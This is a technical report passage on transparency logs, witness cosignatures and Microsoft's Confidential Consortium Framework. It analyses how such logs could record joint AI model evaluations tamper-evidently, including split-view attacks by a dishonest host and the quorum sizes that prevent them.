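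Once a signed root covers the wrong data, readers can't distinguish a correction from tampering. They would have to trust the operator's claim that it was fixing an error caused by a cosmic ray and not removing an embarrassing entry, and the log is meant to make that trust unnecessary.

Browsers have made failed logs fairly easy to replace. Operators divide their logs into shards, each covering certificates that expire within a set period, so a failure affects only one shard. Timestamps from a retired log still count towards the minimum if the log issued them before its retirement. Seven logs had failed before Yeti 2022 did, without affecting web users (Ayer, 2021). In *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome*, DeBlasio (2022) announced the retirement of two more after database failures.

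The stage at which data is damaged also matters. In *Handing random bitflips*, the developer haydentherapper describes a bit flip that occurred after a certificate log had extracted part of a certificate but before it had hashed that part. The operator could not change the hash without breaking the tree, or change the certificate without invalidating the certificate authority's signature. This problem is specific to certificate logs, which hash a processed version of what they receive. An evaluation log could avoid it by hashing each submission exactly as it arrives.

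### Logging the software that an enclave runs

A log can also hold the measurements of enclave software. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a service, introduced in 2024, for AI requests too demanding to run on a phone. Apple records the measurements of all the code on the service's machines in an append-only log. Before sending a request, the user's device checks each machine's attestation and encrypts the request only for machines whose measurements match a release in the log. Apple promises to publish the software for researchers to examine within 90 days of the log entry or when the relevant update becomes available, whichever is sooner.

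Even with the log, Apple could release software that leaks users' data. But users' devices would not accept machines running that software until Apple had put it on the public record, and Apple could not quietly remove the record later.

The same method could show both parties to an evaluation that the agreed code was loaded. Each owner would first inspect the code and compute its measurement. They would then log the measurement and check an inclusion proof for it. When the enclave starts, each owner would compare the enclave's attestation with the logged measurement before sending any secrets.

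If both owners build the code themselves, they could compare the attestation with their own builds and would not need the log. The log is more useful to a regulator who reads the evaluation's result a year later, because it shows which software the owners agreed on, so neither can claim it was a different version. Apple's 90-day interval would not suit an evaluation, because each owner must inspect the code before handing over secrets it cannot take back.

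A log of approved software does not count runs, so the evaluation still needs separate entries for each start and end.

Apple's arrangement also relies heavily on Apple, which approves the software, publishes the log and, in the original version, makes the hardware. The company extended the service to Google's data centres in June 2026. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two additions for these machines, an append-only ledger of all the hardware and attestations that depend on at least two independent vendors for any component that could leak user data. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer. A second vendor would also be valuable in a joint evaluation, because much of the 2026 double-blind pilot depended on Google.

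### What carries over to a log with two rival users

A joint evaluation might produce only a few dozen log entries, so its log doesn't need a merge delay. The operator can add an entry, sign a checkpoint and return an inclusion proof in a single reply, and the enclave can withhold the result until it has that proof. The operator can also rebuild the whole tree from the stored entries before each signature, which would catch an error like Yeti's before it became permanent. Both owners should keep full copies of the log so that the operator can restore lost data, as Let's Encrypt did using Google's copy.

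Chrome's rule about separate operators is also worth copying. The two logs should preferably run different software, because a bug like TesseraCT's could damage both at once if they shared code.

Replacing a failed log is riskier for evaluations than for web certificates. A certificate stops mattering when it expires, but a failed evaluation run remains relevant for as long as anyone cites a later run that passed. If a damaged log were replaced with an empty one, a party with something to hide would have a reason to damage it. The new log should therefore begin with the old log's last checkpoint and a copy of its entries.

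Other protections depend on the scale of the web. One of Cloudflare's logs was receiving 20 to 30 new entries a second when Suvorov looked at it, so readers would quickly notice if the entries stopped. An evaluation log might go weeks without a new entry, and a reader could not tell whether the operator was withholding entries or had none to add. RFC 6962 requires a log with no new entries to sign the same root again with a fresh timestamp at least once per merge delay. The newer three-line checkpoints contain no time, so a log that uses them would need to add a dated entry at regular intervals.

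Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* lets the Chrome team remove a log at any time and for any reason, and the browser then enforces the decision for its users. Two rival organisations running joint evaluations have no equivalent authority over them, so they would have to agree before the first run on what counts as a log failure, who declares it and what happens to unfinished evaluations.

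Certificate Transparency's number of independent monitors would be the hardest thing to reproduce in an evaluation log. Google's team and another user of Ayer's open-source software also noticed the problem with Yeti 2022, and none of them needed DigiCert's help to prove it. An evaluation log may have only two regular readers, who could share an interest in ignoring an awkward entry. With so few readers comparing checkpoints, the operator could also more easily show each owner a different history, unless independent witnesses checked the log.

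## Detecting a log that shows different histories to different readers

A log's operator can deceive a reader by building a second Merkle tree, without breaking the first. Suppose the host of a joint evaluation also operates the log and is secretly helping the model owner. The first run aborts while the model is doing badly, and the second run passes. The test owner submitted its items twice, so it expects to find both runs in the log. A regulator who took no part in the evaluation doesn't know how many runs to expect, so the host builds a second tree for the regulator that omits the aborted run.

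| Position | Entries shown to the test owner | Entries shown to the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | terms of the evaluation | terms of the evaluation |
| 1 | run starts | run starts |
| 2 | run aborts | result: pass |
| 3 | run starts | |
| 4 | result: pass | |

The result can be the same signed statement in both lists if it identifies the model and the tests but not the run, as in the Cambridge protocol for attestable audits. Let a to e be the leaf hashes of the five entries the test owner sees. The host signs a checkpoint for each of these roots:

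```
test owner's root = node(node(node(a, b), node(c, d)), e)
regulator's root  = node(node(a, b), e)
```

The regulator asks for proof that the result is in the log, receives node(a, b), and computes a root that matches its checkpoint. The test owner asks for proofs of the abort and the second start, and they pass too. The operator can keep adding to both lists and provide a valid consistency proof at every step. Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues (2020) point out in *Think Global, Act Local* that an operator can always do this to readers who communicate only with the operator. The operator keeps a separate log for each reader and runs each one honestly.

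The regulator and the test owner discover the split view when they compare checkpoints. No consistency proof can connect the two checkpoints, because the third entry would have to be both the abort and the result. The host might blame a technical fault for the missing proof, but the test owner doesn't need it. The test owner computes the root of the first three entries, node(node(a, b), c), from its own copy, and this differs from the three-entry root that the host signed for the regulator. Because the host signed both histories, the evidence also shows that the host is responsible. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) makes the same point about logs of software updates.

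### Gossip between readers

In gossip, readers exchange checkpoints to find out whether they have all seen the same log. Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter (2015), in *Gossiping in CT*, drafted three ways for web browsers to do this:

  - A browser returns the signed timestamps from a certificate to the website that sent them, and the website passes them on to auditors.
  - Browsers leave checkpoints with the web servers they visit and pick up checkpoints that others have left, in the hope that each one eventually reaches an auditor.
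  - A browser reports directly to an auditor it trusts.

Each timestamp belongs to a particular certificate, so reporting it reveals which website someone visited. In the IETF's *AD Review* of a later draft, a reviewer called the loss of privacy from using a trusted auditor "huge". The reviewer also objected that leaving checkpoints with web servers works only probabilistically and depends on many other people's efforts. The reviewer suggested that auditors contact each other instead. Meiklejohn and colleagues add that web servers could use gossip to track their visitors.

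Privacy is hardest to protect when a log cannot prove that it added a certificate, because somebody then has to report the matching timestamp. A browser could send the timestamp only to the website it came from, but that doesn't help if the website is malicious, so *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (2015) proposes asking users for permission to share it more widely. Two conflicting signed checkpoints would convince anyone who sees them, but an unresponsive log leaves no such evidence, so everyone who receives an alert about it has to repeat the check.

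Gossip also takes time, so victims may rely on a false log before they discover the fork. If an attacker deceives only one person, comparing checkpoints with almost anyone else will reveal it. But if a government shows a false log to a whole country, checkpoints within the country will match, and only contact with someone outside will reveal the fork. Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015) warn in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* that an attacker could use the delay to install malware that disables the checks.

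An attacker who controls the victim's internet connection can also block the exchange. *Fortress* (2026) describes a similar problem with messaging services. Users who want to compare what a server has shown them must do so through that server, which can alter their messages. Digital signatures would prevent this if the users had each other's genuine public keys, but the server also distributes the keys.

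Meiklejohn and colleagues, most of them at Google, quoted an earlier finding that gossip had "next to no deployment in the wild" and blamed the designs. Some schemes work only if a large share of web servers adopt new software. Others require users to contact each other directly but don't specify how they would find one another. Publishing checkpoints on a blockchain can prevent split views, but it makes the log dependent on a slow outside system. *Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (2018) proposes that routers collect the checkpoints that pass through them unencrypted. Users would not have to do anything, but network operators would have to change their equipment, and the routers would detect a fork only after it had happened.

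Even when readers gossip, this may not protect everyone. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026), a formal analysis, found that gossip can identify a log that has shown conflicting histories, but that a dishonest log could still hide from a monitor an entry that a browser had seen. In a related scheme for auditing timestamps, a dishonest monitor could use a faulty inclusion proof to make a harmless certificate seem to be missing. A party to an evaluation might likewise invent a complaint about the log, so an accusation should rest on conflicting signatures wherever possible.

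Two organisations could gossip far more easily than millions of browsers. They know each other, they can exchange public keys when they sign their contract, and they have no browsing history to protect. After every new entry, each owner could sign the checkpoint it received and send it to the other by a route the host doesn't control. If a checkpoint didn't arrive on time, the owner expecting it would know to investigate.

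All of the enclave's messages pass through the host, which could show the enclave one version of the log while the owners compare another. A regulator who reads the log a year later can check it only against the owners' copies, and both owners may prefer the shorter history. The enclave and the regulator therefore both need a checkpoint that includes evidence that other people have seen it.

### Cosignatures from witnesses

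Syta and colleagues proposed collecting this evidence in advance. Before publishing a checkpoint, the operator asks a group of independent witnesses to sign it. A reader checks the operator's and witnesses' signatures and rejects any checkpoint that too few witnesses have signed. Because the reader does not need to contact anyone, an attacker who controls its connection cannot hide a fork by blocking messages. The attacker can only keep the reader from getting an acceptable checkpoint, which the reader will notice.

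With tens of witnesses, or perhaps a few hundred, the operator can simply attach their signatures one after another. For larger groups, Syta and colleagues designed CoSi, which combines all the signatures into one. Each witness i has a secret key x_i and a public key X_i = G^x_i, where G is a fixed element of a mathematical group in which nobody can feasibly recover the exponent. To sign a statement S, each witness picks a fresh random number v_i and sends in V_i = G^v_i. The operator multiplies these values together to get V, then sends every witness the same challenge, c. The witnesses' replies add up to r:

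```
c   = H(V || S)
r_i = v_i - c * x_i
r   = r_1 + r_2 + ... + r_n
```

The signature consists of c and r. A reader multiplies the witnesses' public keys to get X, computes G^r × X^c, and hashes the result with S. The secret keys cancel in the exponent, so the product equals V and the hash equals c. The signature is usually less than 100 bytes, whatever the number of witnesses. If some witnesses are absent, the signature lists them and the reader leaves out their keys.

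The witnesses pass their values along the branches of a tree, and each one combines the values it receives, which speeds up collection. Syta and colleagues tested this on 32 machines that simulated up to 33,825 witnesses, with a round-trip delay of 200 milliseconds. A round with 8,192 witnesses took slightly over two seconds on average and never more than three. Collecting separate signatures became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses. Adding CoSi to Google's Certificate Transparency log software took about 315 lines of code and less than a week of one person's work.

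The operator has to contact the witnesses before each publication, so cosigning suits a log that signs occasionally or in batches. The group of witnesses also can't be open to everyone, because an attacker could then join under thousands of invented names. Gossip can be open to everyone, and Syta and colleagues recommend using cosigning to complement it.

An evaluation would need perhaps a dozen witnesses, and separate signatures are simpler for a group that small. Meiklejohn and colleagues designed such a scheme, in which witnesses never communicate with each other. The log's operator sends each witness the log's latest checkpoint and proves that it extends the last one the witness stored. A reader then asks the witnesses for their recent checkpoints and accepts the newest one that enough of them have signed.

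In simulations with a 100-millisecond delay on all communication, it took about half a second for enough witnesses to accept a new checkpoint under conditions modelled on Certificate Transparency. It took three seconds when a quarter of the witnesses were dishonest and the rest could be offline up to 10% of the time, because the operator had to repeat its requests. Either delay would be tolerable at the start and end of an evaluation run.

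### The current witness protocol

In the newer *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, which the Community Cryptography Specification Project (C2SP) publishes, the log's operator collects the cosignatures and hands them to readers together with the checkpoint. Under the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, each request goes through these steps:

  1. The operator signs a new checkpoint. It sends this to the witness with the size of the last checkpoint that the witness cosigned and a consistency proof from that size to the new one.
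  2. The witness looks up the log's name in its list of supported logs and checks the operator's signature against the public key it holds for that log.
  3. The witness compares the old size in the request with its own record. If they differ, it refuses and returns the size it has on record, so that the operator can prepare the right proof.
  4. The witness verifies the consistency proof. If the new checkpoint has the same size as the one on record, the two roots must be identical.
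  5. The witness saves the new checkpoint as its latest record.
  6. The witness returns its cosignature, which includes the time.

Suppose a witness has cosigned the test owner's checkpoint of three entries, ending with the abort. If the host submits the regulator's three-entry checkpoint, that checkpoint fails at step 4 because the roots differ. Adding a fourth entry to the regulator's list would not help, because no consistency proof connects the cosigned checkpoint to the longer list.

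The rejected request contains a checkpoint that the operator has signed, so it may be evidence of cheating. The specification allows a witness to keep such requests but does not require it to. A contract for a joint evaluation should require the witness to keep them and tell both owners.

The witness must compare each request with its record and update that record in one indivisible operation. Otherwise, if the record stood at 8 entries and requests for 10 and 12 arrived together, both could pass the comparison. The witness might save 12 and then overwrite it with 10. Its record would then lack two entries it had already cosigned, and it could later cosign different ones in their place.

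A witness with no record of a log accepts the first checkpoint it receives without a consistency proof. Witnesses must therefore be in place before the first run, because a witness that joins after a fork can't tell which branch came first. Witnesses also can't connect two logs with different names, so the owners must set the log's name and key in advance.

A developer of Sigsum, an open-source system for logging signed checksums, described how an operator can avoid delays from slow witnesses. The operator sends the new checkpoint to all witnesses at once, publishes it as soon as enough have replied, and leaves any late witness out of the next round or rounds. If a request timed out and the operator does not know what the witness saved, it can learn this from the refusal at step 3.

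### What a cosignature covers

*Transparency Log Cosignatures* defines two formats. In the older one, the witness signs a fixed header, the time, and the text of the checkpoint. The signature means that this was the largest consistent tree the witness had seen for that log at that time. The signature and time take up 72 bytes. The newer format, which the specification recommends for new deployments, uses ML-DSA-44, which is designed to resist quantum computers, and takes up 2,428 bytes. Five cosignatures in this format add about 12 KB to a checkpoint, which is not a problem for a log that may sign only a few dozen checkpoints.

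The cosignature doesn't guarantee anything in the entries or in the optional lines that an operator may add below a checkpoint's three mandatory ones. The newer format leaves these optional lines out of the signed message. If an operator put the number of runs in one of them, it could show different numbers to different readers, so the count belongs in the entries.

The timestamp protects readers from an outdated view of the log. Suppose the fifth entry records that the model passed, and the owners then repeat the evaluation and the model fails. The host could keep showing the regulator the five-entry checkpoint, with its genuine signatures. Sigsum's *checkpoint timestamp continued* (2021) observes that nobody could prove misconduct afterwards, because neither the log nor the witnesses signed anything false. It suggests that readers insist on recent timestamps.

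A witness can cosign an unchanged checkpoint again with a new timestamp, so a log that has been idle for weeks can show that it is up to date without adding dated entries. Honest witnesses that have signed a longer version of the log will refuse to re-sign a shorter one.

How recent a checkpoint must be depends on the log. Engineers in the Sigsum discussion noted that some logs might sign every six hours, while a year-old checkpoint could be legitimate in a very slow log. For an evaluation, the regulator might ask for same-day cosignatures.

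An enclave may be unable to apply such a rule if the host controls its clock. Syta and colleagues solved a similar problem in their timestamping service by letting the client submit a random number. The enclave could write a new random number into a log entry and accept only a cosigned checkpoint that includes that entry, since an older checkpoint could not include it.

The witness protocol does not yet have a settled way to guarantee that monitors see the same log as everyone else. Its developers suggest that monitors may need to collect more cosignatures than ordinary readers do, but they are still discussing how.

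### How many cosignatures to require

A host can split even honest witnesses by sending one branch to half of them and the other to the rest, and each witness will still see a consistent log. Readers must therefore require enough cosignatures that any two groups of signers overlap.

Suppose there are n witnesses and a reader requires k cosignatures on each checkpoint. Two conflicting checkpoints need 2k cosignatures in total, so at least 2k − n witnesses must have signed both, which an honest witness would never do. The log is therefore safe from a split view as long as fewer than 2k − n witnesses are dishonest. It can also keep working with up to n − k witnesses offline.

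| Cosignatures required | Fewest witnesses that must sign both branches | Dishonest witnesses tolerated | Offline witnesses tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 7 | 6 | 0 |

If a log requires signatures from five of its seven witnesses, two dishonest witnesses cannot get two conflicting branches accepted. They can sign both, but each branch still needs three honest signers, and an honest witness signs only one branch. The attack would therefore need six honest witnesses, and there are only five. With three dishonest witnesses, the attack becomes possible because each branch needs only two of the four honest ones.

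Requiring five of seven signatures fits a standard rule that a system needs 3f + 1 members and 2f + 1 signatures to tolerate f dishonest members. Here f is 2. Syta and colleagues mention the rule in a footnote but leave the threshold to each reader, and Meiklejohn and colleagues give it as one case of a more general formula. The system can tolerate only two missing signatures in total, so if two dishonest witnesses refuse to sign, all five honest ones must be online. Meiklejohn and colleagues consider perfect availability unrealistic. In an evaluation, a missing witness would usually delay the start of a run or a result, which is inconvenient but harmless if the rules allow for it.

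Some rules in current use give much less protection. In *Named policies for Sigsum*, Rudberg (2026) gives three of five witnesses as an example of a simple rule, and one of Sigsum's test policies requires two of three "to give reasonable reliability". Under either rule, two quorums may share only one witness, so one dishonest witness is enough for a split view. A poster by Möller, another developer on the project, assumes an attacker who controls the log and a few of its witnesses, and neither rule would reliably prevent such an attacker from creating a split view.

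The calculation also assumes that all readers use the same list of witnesses. If the regulator and the test owner trust different sets of seven witnesses, the two groups of signers may not overlap. Meiklejohn and colleagues leave changing the list to future research. The owners could avoid this problem by keeping one list for the whole evaluation, including any restarts.

A witness that loses its records counts as dishonest, since it may cosign a branch that conflicts with one it cosigned earlier. A log with witnesses still needs a reader that downloads every entry and rebuilds the root. The security proof by Meiklejohn and colleagues relies on such a reader, which they call a mirror.

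If a split view succeeds despite the quorum, comparing the two checkpoints reveals every witness that signed both. But the protocol doesn't require a witness to keep any checkpoint except its latest. Transparency.dev's *Hardening Witnesses with Confidential Computing* explains that this makes misuse of a witness's key harder to detect than misuse of a log's key. The owners should therefore save every cosigned checkpoint they receive.

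### The witness network in 2026

Several organisations now run witnesses, but most are still for testing. TrustFabric, the Google team behind its Certificate Transparency logs, started an early network called OmniWitness. It covered logs for several software projects, but participants struggled to keep the software and the list of logs up to date. TrustFabric then developed the ArmoredWitness, a small device with open-source hardware and software that a volunteer can plug in at home or at work.

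There are 15 of these devices, held by trusted custodians, according to Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*. The article acknowledges that TrustFabric, the operator, is the only organisation staking its reputation on them. A public log of the devices' software makes it harder to slip in a malicious update. Even so, rivals calculating a quorum would be wise to count all 15 as one witness, because a single fault or pressure on Google could affect every device. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* raises the same objection to using two logs run by one group.

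Google also runs a development witness and a staging witness (a near-final version for testing). In April 2026, it was still preparing a production witness. Google warns that it may reset the development witness without notice, which would erase the record the witness needs for detecting a fork.

In November 2026, IPng Networks, which operates the Halloumi certificate logs, had a testing witness and a staging witness and was building a production witness with no launch date. The company has tested the staging witness with 50,000 logs and 600 requests a second, so a few evaluation logs would add little to its workload. IPng promises support until December 2029 but runs the testing and staging witnesses on a best-effort basis.

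Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes another test system, which the developers of the Sunlight logging software use to try out their latest versions. They warn that users may well run into bugs. The witness stores its keys in ordinary software, and its monitoring doesn't page anyone during an outage.

Sigsum already has a policy for production use, with witnesses from Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN and Tillitis. Rudberg acknowledges that all three companies have the same parent company and expects later policies to add more independent witnesses.

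Witnesses can also run inside enclaves. The Transparency.dev Summit's *Confidential computing* session presented this as an easier way to expand a network that relied mainly on custom hardware. A prototype called Buoyant Breeze runs in Google's cloud on AMD processors with memory encryption. Google's key service holds the witness's signing key and lets only software with an approved hash use it. A public record shows which hash is approved and who else could reach the key, so outsiders can inspect the source code and settings. This reduces the need to trust the witness's operator but increases reliance on AMD and Google.

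Google's involvement would be awkward in some evaluations, such as the 2026 double-blind pilot, where it owned the model and supplied the cloud. If that pilot had used a cosigned log, the ArmoredWitness devices, Google's own witnesses and Buoyant Breeze would all have depended on Google. If each independent organisation counts once, the operators described here could not yet supply seven production witnesses for a joint evaluation, so the owners would have to recruit some of their own.

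### Choosing witnesses for two rivals

Witnessing a log takes little work. A witness stores one checkpoint per log and sees only hashes, so neither owner has to show it any entries, though it does learn how many entries the log has and when they arrive. A university, an audit firm or a standards institute could serve as a witness without handling the model or the test items.

The owners are also natural candidates for witnesses. If every reader, including the enclave, requires cosignatures from both owners, a split view is possible only if both are dishonest, so each owner can protect itself without trusting anyone else. But either owner can stop the log by refusing to sign. A model owner that expects a bad result could block it by pretending that its witness had crashed.

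Syta and colleagues raise a similar concern about certificate authorities that could veto each other's certificates, and they suggest that good communication between administrators would help. For device makers, they propose an emergency rule that lets a user manually install an update with few or no cosignatures. Neither remedy suits two rivals. Communication won't help if an owner is blocking a result on purpose, and an emergency rule would let the host bypass the witnesses when they are most needed.

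A joint evaluation could instead require both owners' cosignatures only for the entry that starts a run. An owner who refused to sign would prevent the run but would not hide anything. The entry that records an abort or a result would need cosignatures from only five of seven other witnesses, so neither owner could block the record of how a run ended.

How the owners choose the seven also matters. If each owner names two and they agree on the other three, an owner that corrupts both of its nominees still can't use them to split the view, or to block the log while the other five are online. If each owner named three, either owner's nominees could do both.

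This arrangement still fails if the owners cooperate against the regulator, because their four nominees are enough for a split view. The regulator could run an eighth witness whose cosignature is always mandatory. The enclave would also have to enforce this rule, or the host could show the regulator's witness one branch and the enclave another. The owners and the regulator can confirm that it does if the list of witnesses is part of the enclave's measured software. However, the regulator could then halt an evaluation by withholding its cosignature.

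For evaluations between states, the witnesses could form national or regional groups, an idea that Syta and colleagues suggest for other uses. A checkpoint would need approval from enough groups, and each group's approval would require cosignatures from enough of its members. The arithmetic for groups is then the same as for single witnesses. If two of three groups must approve, one dishonest group could help the operator show different histories to different readers. If all three must approve, any group could stop the log. Requiring three of four groups is the smallest arrangement that can withstand either one dishonest group or one absent group.

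## Confidential ledgers that run inside enclaves

A confidential ledger is meant to prevent a false history from being signed at all, whereas witnesses stop one by refusing to sign it. The software that keeps the record runs inside enclaves, which also hold the signing key, so the company that runs the machines cannot make the software sign whatever the company wants.

The main example is the Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), open-source software from Microsoft. *Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Alder and colleagues, 2023) describes a service with several nodes, each with its own enclave. Operators run the machines, a consortium of members governs the service, and users send it requests. In a joint evaluation, the model owner and the test owner would be the members, and the main user would be the enclave that runs the model. That enclave would be separate from the ledger's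 own enclaves, which would not need to receive the weights or the test items.

Developers write the application code that handles requests, so the ledger can enforce rules about its entries. For example, it could reject an entry for the start of a run if an earlier run has no recorded end. With an ordinary transparency log, the operator decides what to accept.

### From request to receipt

Suppose the ledger has three nodes and the evaluation enclave wants to record the start of the second run.

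  1. The evaluation enclave opens an encrypted connection that ends inside one of the ledger's enclaves, so the operator cannot read or alter the request. It recognises the ledger by its service identity, a certificate whose private key all the nodes share. The node checks that this user may make this request.
  2. One node, called the primary, runs the application code, which updates a set of tables holding the ledger's current state.
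  3. The primary encrypts any changes to private tables with a key called the ledger secret, which the nodes also share. It leaves changes to public tables readable, appends both kinds to the ledger, and replies with a transaction ID.
  4. The primary copies the new entry to the other nodes.
  5. At intervals, the primary signs the Merkle root of the whole ledger and appends the signature as an entry of its own.
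  6. When a majority of the nodes (here, two of the three) hold that signature entry, the ledger counts it and everything before it as committed.
  7. The evaluation enclave asks for a receipt, which contains a signature on the root and an inclusion proof. Anyone who knows the service identity can check it offline.

After step 3, the ledger has executed the request but not committed it, and a crash can still erase the entry. Each transaction ID consists of a view (a period with one primary) and a position in the ledger, so 2.42 is position 42 in view 2. Suppose the last signature entry was 2.40 and the entry recording the start of the run is 2.42. If the primary crashes before signing again, the other nodes elect a new primary, which discards everything after 2.40 and begins view 3 at position 41. The status of 2.42 then changes from pending to invalid. Invalid and committed are both final,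 unless the whole service has to recover from a disaster.

The evaluation enclave should wait for the receipt before it starts the model, and for another receipt before it releases a result. If it started the model as soon as it received the reply, the operator could crash the primary at that moment, and the run would go ahead with no recorded start.

A node that crashes cannot resume from its own disk, because the operator might have replaced the data with an older copy. It has to rejoin as a new node with a new identity. The ledger therefore needs no separate protection against rollback, at least while a majority of the nodes keep running.

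### Performance

Howard and colleagues tested CCF on virtual machines in Microsoft's UK data centres, each with 16 cores and 128 GB of memory. The application stored and retrieved 20-character private messages. With three nodes and up to 1,000 requests in progress at once, the service handled at least 65,000 requests a second. They also compared a five-node service running in Intel's SGX enclaves with the same software running outside enclaves.

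| Application language | Writes per second, in enclaves | Writes per second, no enclaves | Reads per second, in enclaves | Reads per second, no enclaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 64,800 | 118,000 | 881,000 | 1,240,000 |
| JavaScript | 15,700 | 33,700 | 90,700 | 219,000 |

Enclaves roughly halved the rate of writes, but even the slowest configuration is thousands of times faster than an evaluation needs. The delay before commitment matters more. In a test with one node and one user, replies took 1.2 to 1.3 milliseconds, or 2.3 milliseconds when the request triggered a signature. The node signed once every 100 transactions. An evaluation ledger might take weeks to record that many, so it should sign after every entry, and the lower throughput would still be ample.

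Another test killed the primary of a three-node service. Reads continued, but writes stopped until the remaining nodes elected a new primary. Two of the three members then voted to replace the dead node. CCF is designed for accidental failures like these. Howard and colleagues assume that operators do not deliberately attack the service's availability, which would be a risky assumption if one of the rival owners ran all the nodes.

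### What the owners would vote on

The members govern CCF through a constitution, a short program that lists the possible changes and the votes each one requires. They can vote to approve new enclave software, admit or remove nodes, add users or members, and amend the constitution. Each member signs its proposals and votes, and CCF writes them to public tables, so anyone with a copy of the ledger can check who approved what.

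The default constitution requires a strict majority of members. If the model owner and the test owner are the only members, both must agree, so each has a veto. This prevents the model owner from installing software that ignores aborts, and the test owner from installing software that reveals the model owner's private entries.

An owner who expected a bad result could use the same veto to stop the ledger. A three-node service survives one crash but not two, so the owner could refuse to approve a replacement for the first crashed node and wait for another to fail. The constitution can reduce this danger by setting different rules for different actions. For example, it could let either owner replace a crashed node with one that runs software both owners have already approved.

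These votes give a regulator little protection if the owners cooperate with each other. Every approved node receives the service's private key, so the owners could approve software that signs any history they choose, then issue receipts for a ledger that omits both the aborted run and the vote approving that software. Howard and colleagues' design assumes that the members are independent parties. To protect the regulator, the constitution could forbid changes to the software or to itself until the evaluation is over. Alternatively, the regulator could join as a third member with a veto over such changes.

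### Recovery after most of the nodes fail

If too many nodes fail for a majority to remain, the ledger stops. The operator can then start a new service from a copy of the ledger files:

  1. The new service restores the public entries.
  2. A member proposes opening the service, in a proposal that names both the old and the new service identity, and the members vote.
  3. The members submit their recovery shares, which together unlock the private entries.

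CCF creates the shares in advance. It encrypts the ledger secret with another key, splits that key into n shares, and encrypts each share so that only one member can decrypt it. Any k shares are enough to rebuild the key, while fewer than k reveal nothing about it. CCF stores the encrypted secret and the encrypted shares in the ledger.

With two owners, both possible values of k have drawbacks. If k is 1, either owner alone could decrypt all the private entries from a copy of the ledger files. If k is 2, neither owner could do this alone, but either could make the private entries unrecoverable by losing its key or claiming to have lost it. Giving a third share to a regulator and keeping k at 2 would allow recovery after one key is lost. However, the regulator and one owner could together read the other owner's private entries, so the owners should not put anything in the ledger that would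 be disastrous to reveal.

Recovery can also lose committed entries, because the surviving copy may not be the latest one. A dishonest operator could exploit this by shutting down the nodes and restarting from a copy made just before an abort. The new service has a different identity, which reveals that a recovery took place but not whether any entries are missing. *CCF Profile for COSE Receipts* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) warns about this kind of truncation and advises users to check that the new ledger still includes the entries for which they hold receipts.

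The test owner could make that check before voting to open the new service, and refuse if its receipt for the abort no longer matches. A regulator who starts a review a year later would have no old receipts of its own, so both owners should send the regulator copies of their receipts as they receive them.

### How an outsider checks a receipt

In June 2026 the IETF, which sets internet standards, published a general format for receipts, *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026). It defines receipts of inclusion and of consistency for the kind of Merkle tree that certificate logs use. CCF's tree has the same shape but different leaves, so it needs a separate profile, which Birkholz and colleagues are drafting. An early reviewer judged the draft ready in April 2026, and its working group has since requested publication, according to the IETF's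 *Review request* (2026).

Under the draft, each leaf combines three values:

```
leaf = H(transaction hash || H(commit evidence) || data hash)
```

The data hash covers the record that the user submitted, such as the start of a run. The transaction hash covers everything the ledger stored for that entry, including internal details that only a full audit needs. The commit evidence is a value that the ledger reveals only after the entry is committed. Because the operator doesn't have this value before then, a node can save entries and signatures to disk early without letting the operator build a receipt for an entry that a crash might still erase.

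The verifier hashes the submitted record, confirms that the result matches the data hash, and computes the leaf. It then computes the root as in a certificate log, except that each hash in the proof carries a bit showing whether it goes on the left or the right. Finally, it checks the service's signature on the computed root. The receipt omits the root because poorly written software might otherwise check the signature on a supplied root without confirming that the entry leads to it.

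CCF omits the prefixes that certificate logs use to distinguish leaves from nodes. It doesn't need them because a leaf's hash input is always 96 bytes and a node's is always 64, so confusing the two would require a hash collision.

The draft suggests that the left and right bits can also give an entry's position, but this doesn't work for an incomplete branch. In a tree of seven entries, the last entry's proof has two hashes, both on the left. The bits therefore read as binary 11, or position 3, when the entry is actually at position 6, counting from zero. Because the order of runs matters, the application should write the run number into each record.

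Birkholz and colleagues define only inclusion proofs for CCF. An outsider with two receipts can confirm that each entry was in the ledger at some point, but has no standard short proof that the later version of the ledger extends the earlier one. Checking that requires a copy of the ledger.

### What Microsoft offers in 2026

Microsoft designed Azure Managed CCF to host CCF services that customers govern themselves. According to Microsoft's *Overview of Azure Managed Confidential Consortium Framework*, members agreed on a constitution and had to approve changes to the rules. Microsoft is now withdrawing the service, with no further updates or support, so the owners could no longer rely on it to host a CCF service that they govern. Microsoft recommends Azure confidential ledger instead.

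Azure confidential ledger also runs on CCF. Since March 2025 it has cost about $3 a day per ledger, plus storage. A typical use is to store hashes of files kept elsewhere. Snodgrass (2026), in *Confidential Ledger*, reports that customers can now back up their ledgers to storage they control and inspect them offline, which would let each owner keep its own copy. But the service does not yet support shared governance. Microsoft promised future support for a consortium of several parties on its *Architecture* page in 2024, and was still describing the feature as coming soon in late November 2026. Two owners who want votes of their own would have to deploy the open-source CCF software themselves or hire someone to operate it.

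Microsoft also runs the Signing Transparency Ledger, a public CCF ledger that records software signatures for only a few of its own services, including the one that verifies attestations for Azure customers. The ledger is generally available, issues receipts in the draft format, and uses AMD's SEV-SNP enclaves instead of Intel's SGX.

The security company IOActive examined the ledger's code between April and June 2025. It found one medium-risk problem, which was resolved during the assessment, and concluded that the service met its security commitments, though some of those assurances depend on the hardware (*Code Review & Dynamic Fuzzing of Microsoft’s Signing Transparency*, 2025).

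### When the hardware fails

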